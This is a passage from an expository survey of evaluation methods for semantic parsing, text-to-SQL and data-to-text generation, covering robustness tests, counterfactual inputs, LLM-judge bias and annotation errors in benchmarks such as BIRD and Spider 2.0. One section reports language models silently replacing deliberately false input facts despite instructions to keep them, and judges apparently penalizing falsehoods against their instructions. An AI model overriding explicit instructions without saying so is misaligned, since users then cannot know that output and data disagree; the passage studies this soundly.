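Suppose a parser misses that the boy is the one who would go. All five of its statements are correct, so P is 1 and R is 5/6, which gives a score of about 0.91. But the relation it missed is the only one the sentence leaves implicit, and arguably the only difficult part of the sentence.

By 2023, AMR parsers had reached Smatch scores close to, or even above, the level of agreement between human annotators. That year, Jonas Groschwitz and colleagues created GrAPES, a set of tests that scores parsers separately on 36 phenomena. Parsers generally did well on common words and simple relations, but much worse on rare word senses and on references that depend on context. Such cases make up a small part of most sentences, so they have little effect on the overall Smatch score.

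In the same year, Allyson Ettinger and colleagues asked GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 to write AMR graphs, with and without examples in the prompt. The models reliably reproduced the basic format and often identified the main event and its participants, but almost none of their graphs were fully correct, even with examples.

Unfamiliarity with the notation could explain these errors, so the researchers also asked for the same information in plain English, for instance by asking the model to identify the main event of a sentence. The models made similar errors, which is evidence against the idea that they understood the sentences perfectly and just couldn't write the graphs. The evidence is inconclusive because questions about events and their participants require grammatical analysis, which many fluent speakers would also find difficult. All three models are also long outdated.

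Fine-tuning gives much better results. Zhang, Meng and Bos (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Semantic Parsing*, trained open language models with up to nine billion parameters to produce a related representation that also covers negation and gives the exact sense of each word. The best model had a Smatch score of 90.7 on ordinary test sentences, compared with 87.4 for the best earlier parser.

Zhang, Meng and Bos also used 500 sentences containing word senses absent from the training data. Parsers tend to give an unknown word its first sense in the dictionary, which is often right by luck, so every sentence includes a new word whose first sense is wrong. In one example, a birdwatcher sees "a harrier, a golden eagle, and a hobby". The hobby is a small falcon, but the dictionary lists the pastime first. When the researchers added dictionary definitions to the input, the models became nearly twice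 as good as earlier parsers at choosing the right sense for these words. On the ordinary test sentences, the same definitions raised the best model's Smatch score by less than one point.

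## Tests with reworded questions and altered data

Holding out query structures tests whether a system can combine familiar parts in new ways. It shows less about how a parser finds the right column for a word, or whether a generator takes its facts from the input or from memory. To study these questions, researchers change an example so that a shortcut and a correct reading produce different outputs.

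The right change to a test example depends on the shortcut researchers suspect. If a parser may rely on certain words, they reword the question without changing its meaning, so the correct query stays the same. If the parser may ignore part of the question, they change a word or number that alters the meaning, so the query should change too. If a generator may be repeating memorized facts, they put false ones in the input, which a faithful text should repeat. They then compare results before and after the change. The comparison is fair only if the changed example is no harder than the original, but it is often harder.

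### Questions that repeat column names

One question in Spider is "How many pets have a greater weight than 10?" Its gold query is:

`SELECT count(*) FROM pets WHERE weight > 10`

The question contains the names of both the table and the column, so a parser can find them by comparing spellings. *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Awadallah and colleagues, 2020) rewords it as "How many pets are over 10 lbs?" The query stays the same, but the parser now has to connect pounds with weight. The table also has a column for the pets' ages, so a guess could easily be wrong.

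Many of Spider's questions are like this because the students who wrote them knew SQL and could see the databases. Deng and colleagues found that 39.2 percent of the questions in Spider's development data name every column that the query compares with a value. The figure is 3.9 percent for GeoQuery and zero for ATIS. Several leading parsers of the time had a component for finding exact matches between the question and the names in the database, so their developers had partly built in the dependence on matching names.

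The table shows accuracy, in percent, on four tests that researchers made from Spider's development data. The first three rows are for RAT-SQL, a leading parser of 2020, combined with the pretrained model BERT. The last row is for PICARD, a fine-tuned version of T5 that rejects invalid SQL as it generates a query.

| Test | Change | Examples | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Syn | Synonyms replace the names of tables and columns | 1,034 | Exact match | 69.7 | 48.2 |
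| Spider-Realistic | Column names disappear or become paraphrases | 508 | Execution accuracy | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| Spider-DK | Questions require knowledge of the subject | 535 | Exact match | 73.3 | 40.9 |
| Dr.Spider | 17 changes to questions, databases and queries | about 15,000 | Execution accuracy | 76.6 | 65.9 |

### Synonyms and background knowledge

*Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced Spider-Syn, a dataset in which four graduate students replaced words in the questions with common synonyms, such as "nation" for "country" and "clients" for "customers". They kept a few words with no better alternative, such as "name" and "age".

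RAT-SQL lost more than 21 points. Its accuracy at choosing which columns to return fell sharply, but it still got nearly as many of the SQL keywords right as before. When Gan and colleagues added the synonyms to the parser's description of the database, exact match rose to 62.6 percent without any retraining, though this was an ideal case because they added the same synonyms that the questions used. The parser had evidently kept most of its ability to work out what kind of query a question needed but had lost the link between the words and the columns, which is a much more specific failure than not understanding the question.

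The study's first author reworded all 508 questions in Spider-Realistic. RAT-SQL's accuracy fell by ten points, but the comparison is rough because the earlier figure covers all of Spider's development data, while the 508 questions come from a more complex part of it. When the parser couldn't look at the contents of the database, its accuracy fell by more, from 69.8 to 52.4 percent. The contents can provide another clue, since a question that mentions France probably concerns a column that contains the word "France".

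Spider-DK is about domain knowledge, meaning things that users take for granted about a subject. Gan, Chen and Purver (2021), in *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization*, selected 535 questions and changed 265 of them. The changes led to errors such as these:

- To sort people from oldest to youngest, a query must put ages in descending order but dates of birth in ascending order. One parser put dates of birth in descending order, probably because such phrases occur more often with ages in the training data.
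- "American airlines" requires the condition that the country is "USA", which the parser left out.
- "Abandoned dogs" requires the value 1 in a column called `abandoned_y`. The parser computed the average age of all dogs instead.

RAT-SQL with BERT was right on 92.0 percent of 125 related questions from its own training data. It had fitted these examples without learning the knowledge behind them in a form it could use elsewhere.

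The fall from 73.3 to 40.9 percent probably exaggerates this problem. Adding "abandoned" to a question about dogs also adds a condition to the query, so the new question would be harder even for a parser with all the necessary knowledge. Some knowledge is also impossible to infer. Gan and colleagues asked five graduate students in computer science to write the query for a GeoQuery question about the number of major cities. None got it right, because in GeoQuery a major city is one with more than 150,000 people. The researchers therefore tried to limit Spider-DK to knowledge similar to that in Spider's training data.

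### Changes to the database and to the meaning

*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested parsers on matching examples before and after each of 17 kinds of change. The table gives PICARD's execution accuracy for seven of them.

| Change | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentence structure, same key words | "List their name and nation" becomes a separate sentence | 79.6 | 78.3 |
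| New words for a column | "whose hometown is not" becomes "who were not born in" | 71.0 | 57.2 |
| New form of a value | "10" becomes "ten" | 72.5 | 53.0 |
| Abbreviated column name | `ranking-points` becomes `rank-pts` | 74.9 | 64.7 |
| Same data stored differently | `fullname` becomes `firstname` and `lastname` | 88.7 | 43.7 |
| Different comparison | "more than" becomes "at least" | 68.0 | 68.0 |
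| Different number | "3 youngest winners" becomes "8 youngest winners" | 83.2 | 77.1 |

The first row works as a control. PICARD lost little accuracy when only the structure of a question changed, and much more when the words for columns and values changed. It therefore depended on matching words, but was not fragile in general.

The largest fall is harder to interpret because the correct query also changes when a database stores years of birth instead of ages, or splits a full name into two columns. PICARD had to write a different and sometimes longer query, so the 45-point fall can't all be attributed to reliance on familiar words. *On the Structural Generalization in Text-to-SQL* (2023) describes a related test, which keeps the question but alters the structure of the database so that a different query becomes correct. Existing parsers also did badly on it.

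PICARD mostly handled changes in meaning correctly. It scored as well on questions with "at least" as on those with "more than", which is evidence that small words affected its output. In one exception, it handled "3 youngest winners" correctly but searched for winners aged 8 when given "8 youngest winners".

Rewording a question without changing its meaning proved difficult. Chang and colleagues asked crowd workers for 500 paraphrases of Spider questions, and only 270 kept the original meaning. They then had a language model write paraphrases, filtered them automatically, and had people with SQL expertise review the rest. The reviewers accepted 63 percent. One of the examples printed in the paper still looks wrong. It turns "Find all airlines that have at least 10 flights" into a request for the number of such airlines. A parser that read this paraphrase correctly would lose a point, because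 it would return a count when the expected answer is a list.

Spider-Syn has a milder version of the same problem. In one question, "puppy" replaces "dog", but the gold query still searches for dogs because the database has no separate entry for puppies. A helpful assistant might well do the same, but under execution accuracy, a parser that searched for "puppy" would be marked wrong for taking the question too literally.

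### Newer text-to-SQL systems

All these parsers are from 2022 or earlier, and a more recent model has almost closed the gap. In *SQLoom*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of the open model Qwen3 with only 1.7 billion parameters. It reached an execution accuracy of 88.7 percent on Spider's development data and lost at most 0.6 points on Spider-Syn, Spider-Realistic and Spider-DK. They also tested agent-based methods, which typically call a larger model such as GPT-4 several times to draft and correct each query. These methods lost between 8.8 and 12.1 points on Spider-DK, and 8.9 points on Spider-Syn. GPT-4 is an old model, so these losses are weak evidence about current models.

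The small model's training resembled the tests. Fu and colleagues used language models to find phrases that the small model was likely to misread, and trained it to prefer the correct SQL over a near miss, such as `>= 2` over `> 2` for "at least two". They also edited questions so that one part of the query had to change, and trained the model to update the other parts that depended on it. They gave it written descriptions of the tables too, which may help as adding synonyms did for RAT-SQL.

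Training can therefore largely remove sensitivity to rewording. It is less clear whether the model would cope equally well with a kind of change that its training did not cover. The three tests have been public for about five years, and developers of new systems know them well. *Text2SQL-Flow* (2025) calls them widely adopted, and *SQL-of-Thought* (2025) uses two of them to test a system of language-model agents.

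### False and invented facts as input

The usual worry with generation is that a model may already know the facts. If the input gives Austin as the capital of Texas, a model that barely reads it can still write a true sentence. A 2024 public challenge within GEM, a long-running project on evaluating text generation, therefore included facts that a model could not have learned. Its organizers also wanted to reduce contamination, the presence of test data in a model's training data, as Mille, Sedoc and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization*.

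The challenge used three versions of its RDF triples. The following made-up example shows the difference:

| Version | Triple | Faithful text |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Texas, capital, Austin | The capital of Texas is Austin. |
| Counterfactual | Texas, capital, Boston | The capital of Texas is Boston. |
| Fictional | Velmora, capital, Tarnis | The capital of Velmora is Tarnis. |

The counterfactual version puts real names in the wrong places, so it may conflict with facts the model learned in training. The fictional version is just as unfamiliar but doesn't conflict with those facts. If a model does worse only on the counterfactual triples, the learned facts are probably interfering. If it does worse on both, it may just have trouble with unfamiliar input.

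Lango and Dušek also ran the systems from their WebNLG comparison on the English versions. The table gives the percentage of texts in which their LLM judge found facts that the input did not support.

| System | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama 3.3 | 2.7 | 20.9 | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuned BART | 52.7 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| Programs by GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

Llama's results look like clear interference from memory. The model added unsupported facts to about eight times as many texts when the input was false as when it was true, but there was no such increase when the input was invented.

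The last row casts some doubt on this. The programs have no memory of the world that could interfere, yet the judge found twice as many additions on counterfactual input. It also accepted the grammar of only 52 percent of their counterfactual texts, compared with 74 percent of the fictional ones. A program usually builds the same sentence around any name, so swapping names should hardly affect its grammar. The judge, again Llama 3.3, may have marked sentences down because they were false. This may also explain some of the increase in Llama's own additions, though probably not all of an eightfold rise.

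Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) object in *FreshTab* that counterfactual and fictional data are unrealistic and could leak into training data like any other data. They say GEM's organizers withheld the test data because of this risk.

### Battles, albums and Upper Sorbian

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale with newer models. They started from questions that Czech and Slovak speakers had written about local subjects, and had a language model turn the questions and answers into triples. They made the counterfactual version by replacing names, dates and other values with others of the same type, and the fictional version by using invented names. This gave 2,847 inputs of one to nine triples each.

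Nine models, with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters, described every input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers in eastern Germany. The researchers prompted the models to use only the information in the triples and to keep all dates and numbers exactly as given. Because this produced more than 100,000 texts, they had an LLM judge, Kimi K3, rate each text's faithfulness from 1 to 5.

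They expected false input to cause many more mistakes, but it lowered scores only slightly. For the 912 factual inputs that had both a counterfactual and a fictional counterpart, the average score was 4.49. It was 0.049 points lower for counterfactual input and 0.030 points lower for fictional input. Language mattered far more. The average over all inputs was 4.87 in English and 3.46 in Upper Sorbian, where the smallest models often failed to produce a sentence in the right language.

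A few texts plainly showed the conflict between the altered data and the real facts. One input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout's text gave the correct year, 1620. Its output also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not been born yet. A smaller model, Tiny Aya, received the false fact that Austria's short name is "PIENAP". Its text left this out and said that Austria is officially the Republic of Austria and lies in the heart of Europe.

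Such cases may have been rare partly because the facts were obscure. A false date can conflict with what a model learned in training only if the model learned the true one. Kochelka and colleagues had each model classify the inputs as factual, counterfactual or fictional. The best model was right 54 percent of the time, and the smallest ones did little better than chance. Many counterfactual inputs therefore probably contradicted nothing the models had learned. But large models also scored almost the same on inputs they had labelled counterfactual (4.92) as on those they had labelled factual (4.94). This suggests that they seldom changed a falsehood even when they detected it, though the two groups contain different inputs and so are not perfectly comparable.

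### How the judge changed the result

A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, rated the same texts. Its scores showed a penalty of 0.177 points for counterfactual input, more than three times the first judge's. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they might have concluded that counterfactual input makes models clearly less faithful.

The researchers could not have seen this problem from DeepSeek's overall agreement with people. On 540 texts that they had rated themselves, DeepSeek's score was within one point of theirs 81 percent of the time. But those texts ranged from perfect English sentences to failed attempts at Upper Sorbian, and a judge can agree with people fairly well by telling good texts from bad ones.

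The penalty, in contrast, is a small difference between the averages of two groups. Suppose a judge wrongly took one point off every eighth counterfactual text and otherwise agreed with people perfectly. All its scores would still be within one point of theirs, but they would show a penalty of 0.125 where none existed. Averaging over thousands of texts removes most random error, but not an error that affects one group more than the other.

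The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions until DeepSeek's scores fitted the 540 texts better. They then rated another 108 texts and measured how closely each model's scores agreed with their ratings, using weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. DeepSeek's kappa fell from 0.56 on the first set to 0.35 on the second. Kimi's stayed at 0.71, so the researchers trusted Kimi more.

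Kimi was biased too. On average, its scores were higher than people's by 0.35 points for factual input but only 0.16 for counterfactual input. This difference of 0.19 is about four times the penalty for counterfactual input in Kimi's scores, so the true effect of such input could be close to zero. Kochelka and colleagues conclude that they can't cleanly separate this effect from the judge's bias or from the difficulty of putting odd facts into words.

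It is unclear why the judges favoured factual input when their instructions told them never to penalize implausible content. When the researchers revealed which inputs were false, DeepSeek raised its scores for those texts by 0.25 points, which suggests it may have been deducting points for falsehood, but its scores then agreed less with people's. When asked to identify the false sentences itself, it called 45 percent of them factual, so it can't simply have recognized them and marked them down.

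### Correcting an error and misreading the input

A text that gives the true date of the battle is unfaithful to the input, but it is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the input. Llama 4 Scout could have produced 1620 in at least two ways. It may have understood the triple and corrected the wrong date, which broke the instruction to keep all dates as given. Or it may have used only the name of the battle and added the date that usually follows it, which is the shortcut the test was designed to find. The text alone doesn't show which happened.

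The album example is clearer. To object that 1848 was before the singer's birth, the model had to read the date and work out what it implied, so its failure to follow instructions depended on understanding the input.

Other errors are better evidence of misreading. One model received a triple in which the character Rákosníček is voiced by Ferdinand d'Este, and wrote that Ferdinand d'Este is voiced by Rákosníček. The triple is false, but reversing it doesn't make it truer, so factual correction can't explain the mistake. A faithfulness score counts this reversal and the corrected date as the same kind of error.

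One way to separate these two explanations is to change the instructions. If models understand false input but prefer to correct it, telling them not to should raise their scores. Kochelka and colleagues ran all the inputs again with a prompt that said some facts were deliberately false and told the models not to correct them or add disclaimers. The average score fell by only 0.012 points, and nearly half the texts were identical to the earlier ones. Deliberate correction was evidently too rare for the instruction to make much difference, though the result would look the same if models occasionally corrected facts and ignored the new instruction.

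Whether a correction is a fault depends on what the text is for. A newspaper that generates match reports from a database would want to know about an impossible date, and its readers would be better off with the true one. But if a model silently replaces a value, neither the newspaper nor its readers will know that the text and the data disagree. The model will also sometimes replace a surprising value that is correct. The best response to the triple about the battle would probably be to report the date as given and point out separately that it looks wrong, but the instructions in this experiment allowed only the sentence itself.

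## Errors and hidden regularities found in the datasets

The tests described so far mostly depend on each reference text describing its data and each gold query answering its question. Researchers who read the examples one by one have often found cases where this is not true, and some of their findings change how published scores should be interpreted.

### Weather forecasts that a program probably wrote

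In the 2017 blog post *You Need to Understand your Corpora! The Weathergov Example*, Reiter argued that a rule-based program had probably written most of the National Weather Service forecasts in WeatherGov.

Reiter's evidence that a program wrote the WeatherGov texts was indirect. The dataset consists of point forecasts, which describe how the weather will change at one place, for example "Patchy frost before 8am. Otherwise, sunny, with a high near 64." Programs can write these fairly easily, and the first commercial one went into use in the early 1990s. By 2017 most large government weather agencies had such programs, often with a forecaster free to edit the result, and the US weather service had worked on them for a long time. Reiter admitted that he didn't know exactly how the service produced its forecasts. But when he contacted Percy Liang, who had collected the dataset, Liang agreed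 that a rule-based program had likely produced the texts.

Most papers that used WeatherGov presented ways to build a generator without writing rules for each subject by hand. If Reiter is right, their weather results show only that a system can recover rules somebody else had already written by hand, which is a much weaker claim. A program with fixed rules describes similar data in similar words, so a network can come close to the reference texts without learning anything about how forecasters choose what to mention. Researchers could not have seen this from the scores, just as they can't tell from a WikiSQL score that one query pattern covers more than half of the dataset.

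Programs also wrote the sentences in COGS and CFQ, but the researchers knew this and designed their experiments around it. Forecasts written by a program aren't necessarily bad. In 2005, Reiter and colleagues found that readers preferred a program's point forecasts to those that forecasters wrote under time pressure. Most of the papers in question also tested their systems on other datasets, so not all of their conclusions depend on WeatherGov.

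### Restaurant descriptions that don't fit their entries

A different problem with texts written by people is that they don't always match the data. Dušek and colleagues, who organized the E2E challenge, compared 50 of the dataset's restaurant descriptions with their entries. Thirty expressed everything in the entry and nothing else, 11 left something out, and nine added something. In samples of the same size from two older restaurant datasets, 47 and 50 descriptions matched exactly. With only 50 texts checked, the true rate of mismatches in E2E could be from about 28 to 54 percent.

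Many of the mismatches are trivial. Writers often didn't say that a place was a restaurant, or called it one when the entry didn't specify. Others are errors. Puzikov and Gurevych read 100 training texts and found that 10 omitted a fact and 12 changed one, for instance by moving a riverside café to the city centre. They also found that 33 of the 5,996 texts for Japanese restaurants describe Chinese ones, perhaps because some workers misread the pictures. For a coffee shop with French food, one worker wrote of "a variety of wines and cheeses", which the entry doesn't mention.

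Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, measured how such texts affect a generator trained on them. Correcting tens of thousands of descriptions by hand would have been expensive, so they used a script to change the entries instead. It searched each description for phrases that express a known value and rebuilt the entry from the values it found. One text placed a coffee shop called Cotto in the city centre and didn't mention its prices, so the script changed the area from "riverside" to "city centre" and deleted the price range. The script made mistakes in 39 of the 200 examples they checked, although it got only 4.2 percent of the individual facts wrong.

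They then trained TGen, the challenge's neural baseline, on the original and the cleaned data, and ran it on the original test entries. They measured its errors as a share of the facts in the input:

`error rate = (added + missing + wrong) / facts in the input`

TGen normally generates several candidate texts and picks the one that seems to fit the entry best. The table gives error rates in percent with and without this selection step, and BLEU scores with it.

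| Training data | Errors without selection | Errors with selection | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.94 | 4.27 | 0.66 |
| Only additions corrected | 13.09 | 3.09 | 0.66 |
| Only omissions corrected | 2.61 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fully cleaned | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.66 |

Cleaning the data helped more than the selection step did, and the two together nearly eliminated errors. The same script cleaned the data and counted the errors, which could have biased the counts, but the researchers read 400 outputs themselves and found only two that the script had misjudged. In samples of 100 outputs, they counted 22 omissions after training on the original data and none after training on the cleaned data.

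Greater accuracy in the data may not account for the whole gain. Rebuilding the entries also made them more varied, with 8,362 different ones in the training data instead of 4,862, and variety can help a network too. Another network improved only slightly after training on the cleaned data, getting 29 percent of the facts wrong instead of 32 percent. But careless descriptions in the training data caused most of TGen's apparent failure to take in the whole entry.

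### How a model learns to omit and to invent

Training makes each reference text more probable given its input. If a description leaves out the price, descriptions without prices become more probable, and nothing marks the omission as a mistake. The organizers had hoped that several descriptions per entry would help systems disregard the occasional bad one, but this mostly didn't work. For example, Puzikov and Gurevych's network left out facts far more often than the people who wrote its training texts did.

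The difference may be due to length. Entries average 5.5 facts in the training data and 6.3 in the development data, on which Puzikov and Gurevych checked their network. A network trained on shorter descriptions may stop too early, as Lake and Baroni's networks did on SCAN.

A model can learn to invent facts in much the same way. If the texts regularly contain things that the data lack, the model learns to include such things and can only guess them from which words usually go together. RotoWire is the clearest case, since much of what its basketball summaries report is not in the tables. A network trained on hundreds of summaries that mention injuries will tend to mention them too, and it has to make them up when the table contains none. The additions in E2E are probably too few and too scattered to have this effect, which would explain why TGen rarely added anything and why correcting additions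 alone helped so little.

ToTTo was designed to prevent mismatches between text and data by changing the texts to fit the data, whereas the E2E script changed the data to fit the texts. Wang did some of both for RotoWire, filling out the tables and reducing the amount of unsupported text. These flaws matter little for a language model that is prompted without being trained on the datasets, because it doesn't learn their writers' habits. It can still lose points for a complete description if the score compares it with an incomplete one.

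### An audit of two text-to-SQL benchmarks

A faulty gold query does more direct damage than a faulty reference text, because it is usually the only standard for judging whether an answer is correct. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection of 498 distinct questions from BIRD's development data, and Spider 2.0-Snow, a much harder successor to Spider that uses large business databases. Only 121 of Spider 2.0-Snow's 547 questions had public gold queries, and the researchers checked all of those.

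They looked for four types of error. An item can have more than one, so the counts add up to more than the totals.

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query's logic doesn't match the question | The question excludes the end points of a range and the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misuses the database | A query about schools also covers school districts | 152 | 44 |
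| The annotators lacked knowledge of the subject | A patient's age is the current year minus the year of birth, even before the birthday | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
| Items with any error | | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils "from grades 1 through 12". The hint that comes with it equates grades 1 through 12 with "K-12", and the gold query sorts the schools like this:

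`ORDER BY T1."Enrollment (K-12)" DESC LIMIT 1`

The K in K-12 stands for kindergarten, so this column also counts children who haven't reached first grade, and a school with a large kindergarten could wrongly rank first. A parser that follows the hint is marked correct whether or not it can interpret the term.

The audit began with an AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 model, which examined every item. It could run up to 30 queries on the database to test the gold query, and then wrote a report. It flagged 274 of the BIRD items. Two of the four researchers then independently checked each flagged item, and all four discussed any disagreement. They confirmed 228. Finally, they searched the same databases for more errors of the kinds they had found, and added those from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise, which had reported 161. The agent had missed 23 of Arcwise's errors, so the researchers'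 further search must have found the remaining 12 of the 263. On Spider 2.0-Snow, they confirmed 70 of the agent's 79 reports and found six more errors themselves.

### How far to trust the audit

Jin and colleagues report errors in more than half of the items, but they count ambiguity as an error, and people often ask ambiguous questions. Excluding every item with an ambiguous question still leaves 185 faulty items in BIRD Mini-Dev (37 percent) and 58 in Spider 2.0-Snow (48 percent). Ambiguity is also a real problem in a test that accepts only one reading.

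The error rate also depends on whether the query is judged alone or together with its question and hint. The K-12 query is fine if the hint is taken as a definition. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports how many gold queries the corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev change. The correctors changed 26.5 percent of the queries when they also repaired questions and hints, and 16.1 percent when they left questions and hints as written. The same 498 items can thus have an error rate of 16 or 53 percent, depending on what counts as an error.

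The agent may have biased the audit's error count in either direction. The reviewers read its arguments before deciding, which may have swayed them, although they rejected about a sixth of its reports. Nobody systematically reviewed the items it didn't flag, and it had missed one in seven of Arcwise's errors, so the audit may well have overlooked some errors.

Other groups have found lower error rates, though most are still high. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random items from BIRD's development data by hand and judged 68 wrong. They also built a program that estimates error rates without human labels. It has four language models from different companies answer each question, and treats it as a warning sign if they agree with one another but not with the gold query. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports corrections to 412 of BIRD's 1,534 development items. For the original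 Spider, *GBV-SQL* (2025) lists 245 errors in the development data, which has 1,034 questions. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) reports by far the lowest figures, but it counts only previously unreported errors that GPT-4o found and the researchers confirmed.

| Source | Data | Items with errors | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NL2SQL-BUGs* | BIRD development data | 7% | GPT-4o, then people; new errors only |
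| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD development data | 27% | People |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 items from the same data | 34% | People |
| Zhou and colleagues | BIRD development data | about 37% | Automatic estimate |
| Jin and colleagues | BIRD Mini-Dev | 53% | AI agent, then people |
| *NL2SQL-BUGs* | Spider development data | 2% | GPT-4o, then people; new errors only |
| *GBV-SQL* | Spider development data | 24% | People |
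| Zhou and colleagues | Spider development data | about 27% | Automatic estimate |

About a third of BIRD's development items appear to be flawed, or more under a strict standard for ambiguity.

Audits by people promoting their own system call for extra caution. GBV-SQL reports 245 dataset errors, 183 of them in questions that its own system had failed. With the faulty items removed, the system's accuracy on Spider was 96.5 percent. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because examining failures more closely than successes mostly turns up reasons to excuse failures.

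### Sixteen systems before and after correction

To see whether the errors affect comparisons between systems, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random items from BIRD's development data and corrected 48 of them, changing 41 queries, 19 questions and 17 hints. They also added rows to the databases for six items, because wrong queries had been returning the right results. They then used both the original and the corrected versions to test all 16 open-source systems from BIRD's public ranking that they could get to work.

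Twelve systems did better on the corrected items and four did worse. CHESS, which had been seventh, rose from 62 to 81 percent and tied for first. MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to fifth. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to 11th, and the previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh.

The researchers compared whole rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original items had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development data, so the sample was reasonably representative. The ranking on the same 100 items after correction had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking on the original items.

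The drop is striking but imprecisely measured. With 16 systems, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true value between about −0.2 and 0.7. Each question is worth one percentage point, so when scores are close, a few questions can move a system several places in the ranking. CHESS's 19-point gain is much harder to attribute to chance than the exact order of the systems.

The new ranking also depends on which parts of the items people correct. When they corrected only the queries, and not the questions or hints, the ranking had a correlation of just 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected items. The experiment is good evidence that the old ranking is unreliable, but weaker evidence that CHESS is among the best systems.

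Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating the effect of a 37 percent error rate on BIRD's ranking. They found that systems whose scores differ by less than about five points can't be reliably distinguished, and that the top system could not be distinguished from the next 20. Errors can also mislead researchers about which methods work better. *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (2024) reports that on corrected gold queries, plain prompts without examples did better than more elaborate prompting techniques.

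### Learning the annotators' habits

Annotation errors can change how systems rank because annotators tend to repeat the same mistakes, whereas random mistakes would lower every system's score more or less equally. One of the most common errors in BIRD is leaving out `DISTINCT` when a question needs it. Suppose a table has one row for each loan, and someone asks how many customers have borrowed money. `COUNT(customer)` counts a customer with two loans twice, while `COUNT(DISTINCT customer)` counts each customer once.

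Jin and colleagues examined 12 questions that CHESS got right only after they had corrected the gold query and nothing else. In 11 of these, CHESS's query already agreed with the corrected one, so a correct answer had been marked wrong. In five of the 12, the original gold query lacked `DISTINCT`. By contrast, the score of SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned for text-to-SQL, fell from 56 to 52 percent. On two of those five questions, it had left out `DISTINCT` as the annotators had, and its answers had been marked correct.

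A model can learn such habits from fine-tuning if the training data contain them, and BIRD's apparently do. Zhu and Choi had SQL experts review about 2,500 random items from BIRD's training data, and the experts corrected 61 percent of them. They then trained a large open model, Qwen3-235B, with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its query returned the same result as the gold query. If the gold query is wrong, this method rewards the model for making the same mistake. Accuracy was 11 to 16 percent higher after training on the corrected items than after training on the original data.

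The same group had helped to correct the test items, so the model may partly have learned the correctors' habits instead of the original annotators'. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rose by 12 to 14 percent on Spider 2.0, which other people annotated.

If a third of the gold queries are wrong and return wrong results, a perfect parser should score about 67 percent on the uncorrected data. Yet the best systems on BIRD's ranking score above 80 percent, according to Zhou and colleagues, and the project's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, gives a human score of 92.96 percent. Some faulty queries do return the right result, and the hidden test set behind these figures may be cleaner than the development data, though Zhou and colleagues suspect that the test data contain similar errors. Any remaining points above 67 percent must come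 from making the same mistakes as the annotators, which both people and programs can do, particularly if they follow the same misleading hints.

Low scores need equally careful interpretation. Zhu and Choi's best system scored 93 to 94 percent on the two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev, whereas earlier results on BIRD had suggested that models were still more than ten points behind people. The system was another open model trained on the corrected items, with some refinements to the rewards.

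### How the benchmarks' makers responded

BIRD's makers have invited error reports since the benchmark's first months. In September 2023 they released a cleaned version of the development data and said they had fixed all the errors they found. The corrections raised GPT-4's accuracy from 46.35 to 49.15 percent. For a second revision in November 2025, five PhD researchers reviewed every development item with help from engineers and master's students, according to the revision notes (BIRD-SQL, 2025). The team rewrote questions, hints and queries, and thanked Arcwise and others for suggestions.

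This was a serious effort, but when Zhou and colleagues looked up their 68 faulty items in the new release, they found 47 unchanged. Part of the gap may come from disagreement about what counts as an error. The BIRD team calls ambiguity an inherent feature of natural language and plans a version of the test in which a system can ask for clarification. That would be closer to how a competent person handles an unclear question, and it would remove much of the reason for counting ambiguity as an error.

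XLANG Lab announced a "major update" on its *Spider 2.0* page, having fixed a problem in the scoring software and recalculated the affected scores. The announcement is dated 29 October 2024, but the year must be a mistake, because the entry appears above news from May 2025 and Jin and colleagues date a revision of the gold queries to 29 October 2025. Their audit used the queries from August 2025, so its 62.8 percent figure describes the benchmark before the update. The announcement does not mention the audit or how many queries changed.

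Some faults in the August version had nothing to do with SQL skill. For seven questions, a system could pass only by deleting quotation marks from its output, although the questions didn't ask for this. A system that understood such a question perfectly would fail it unless its developers had studied the expected answers.

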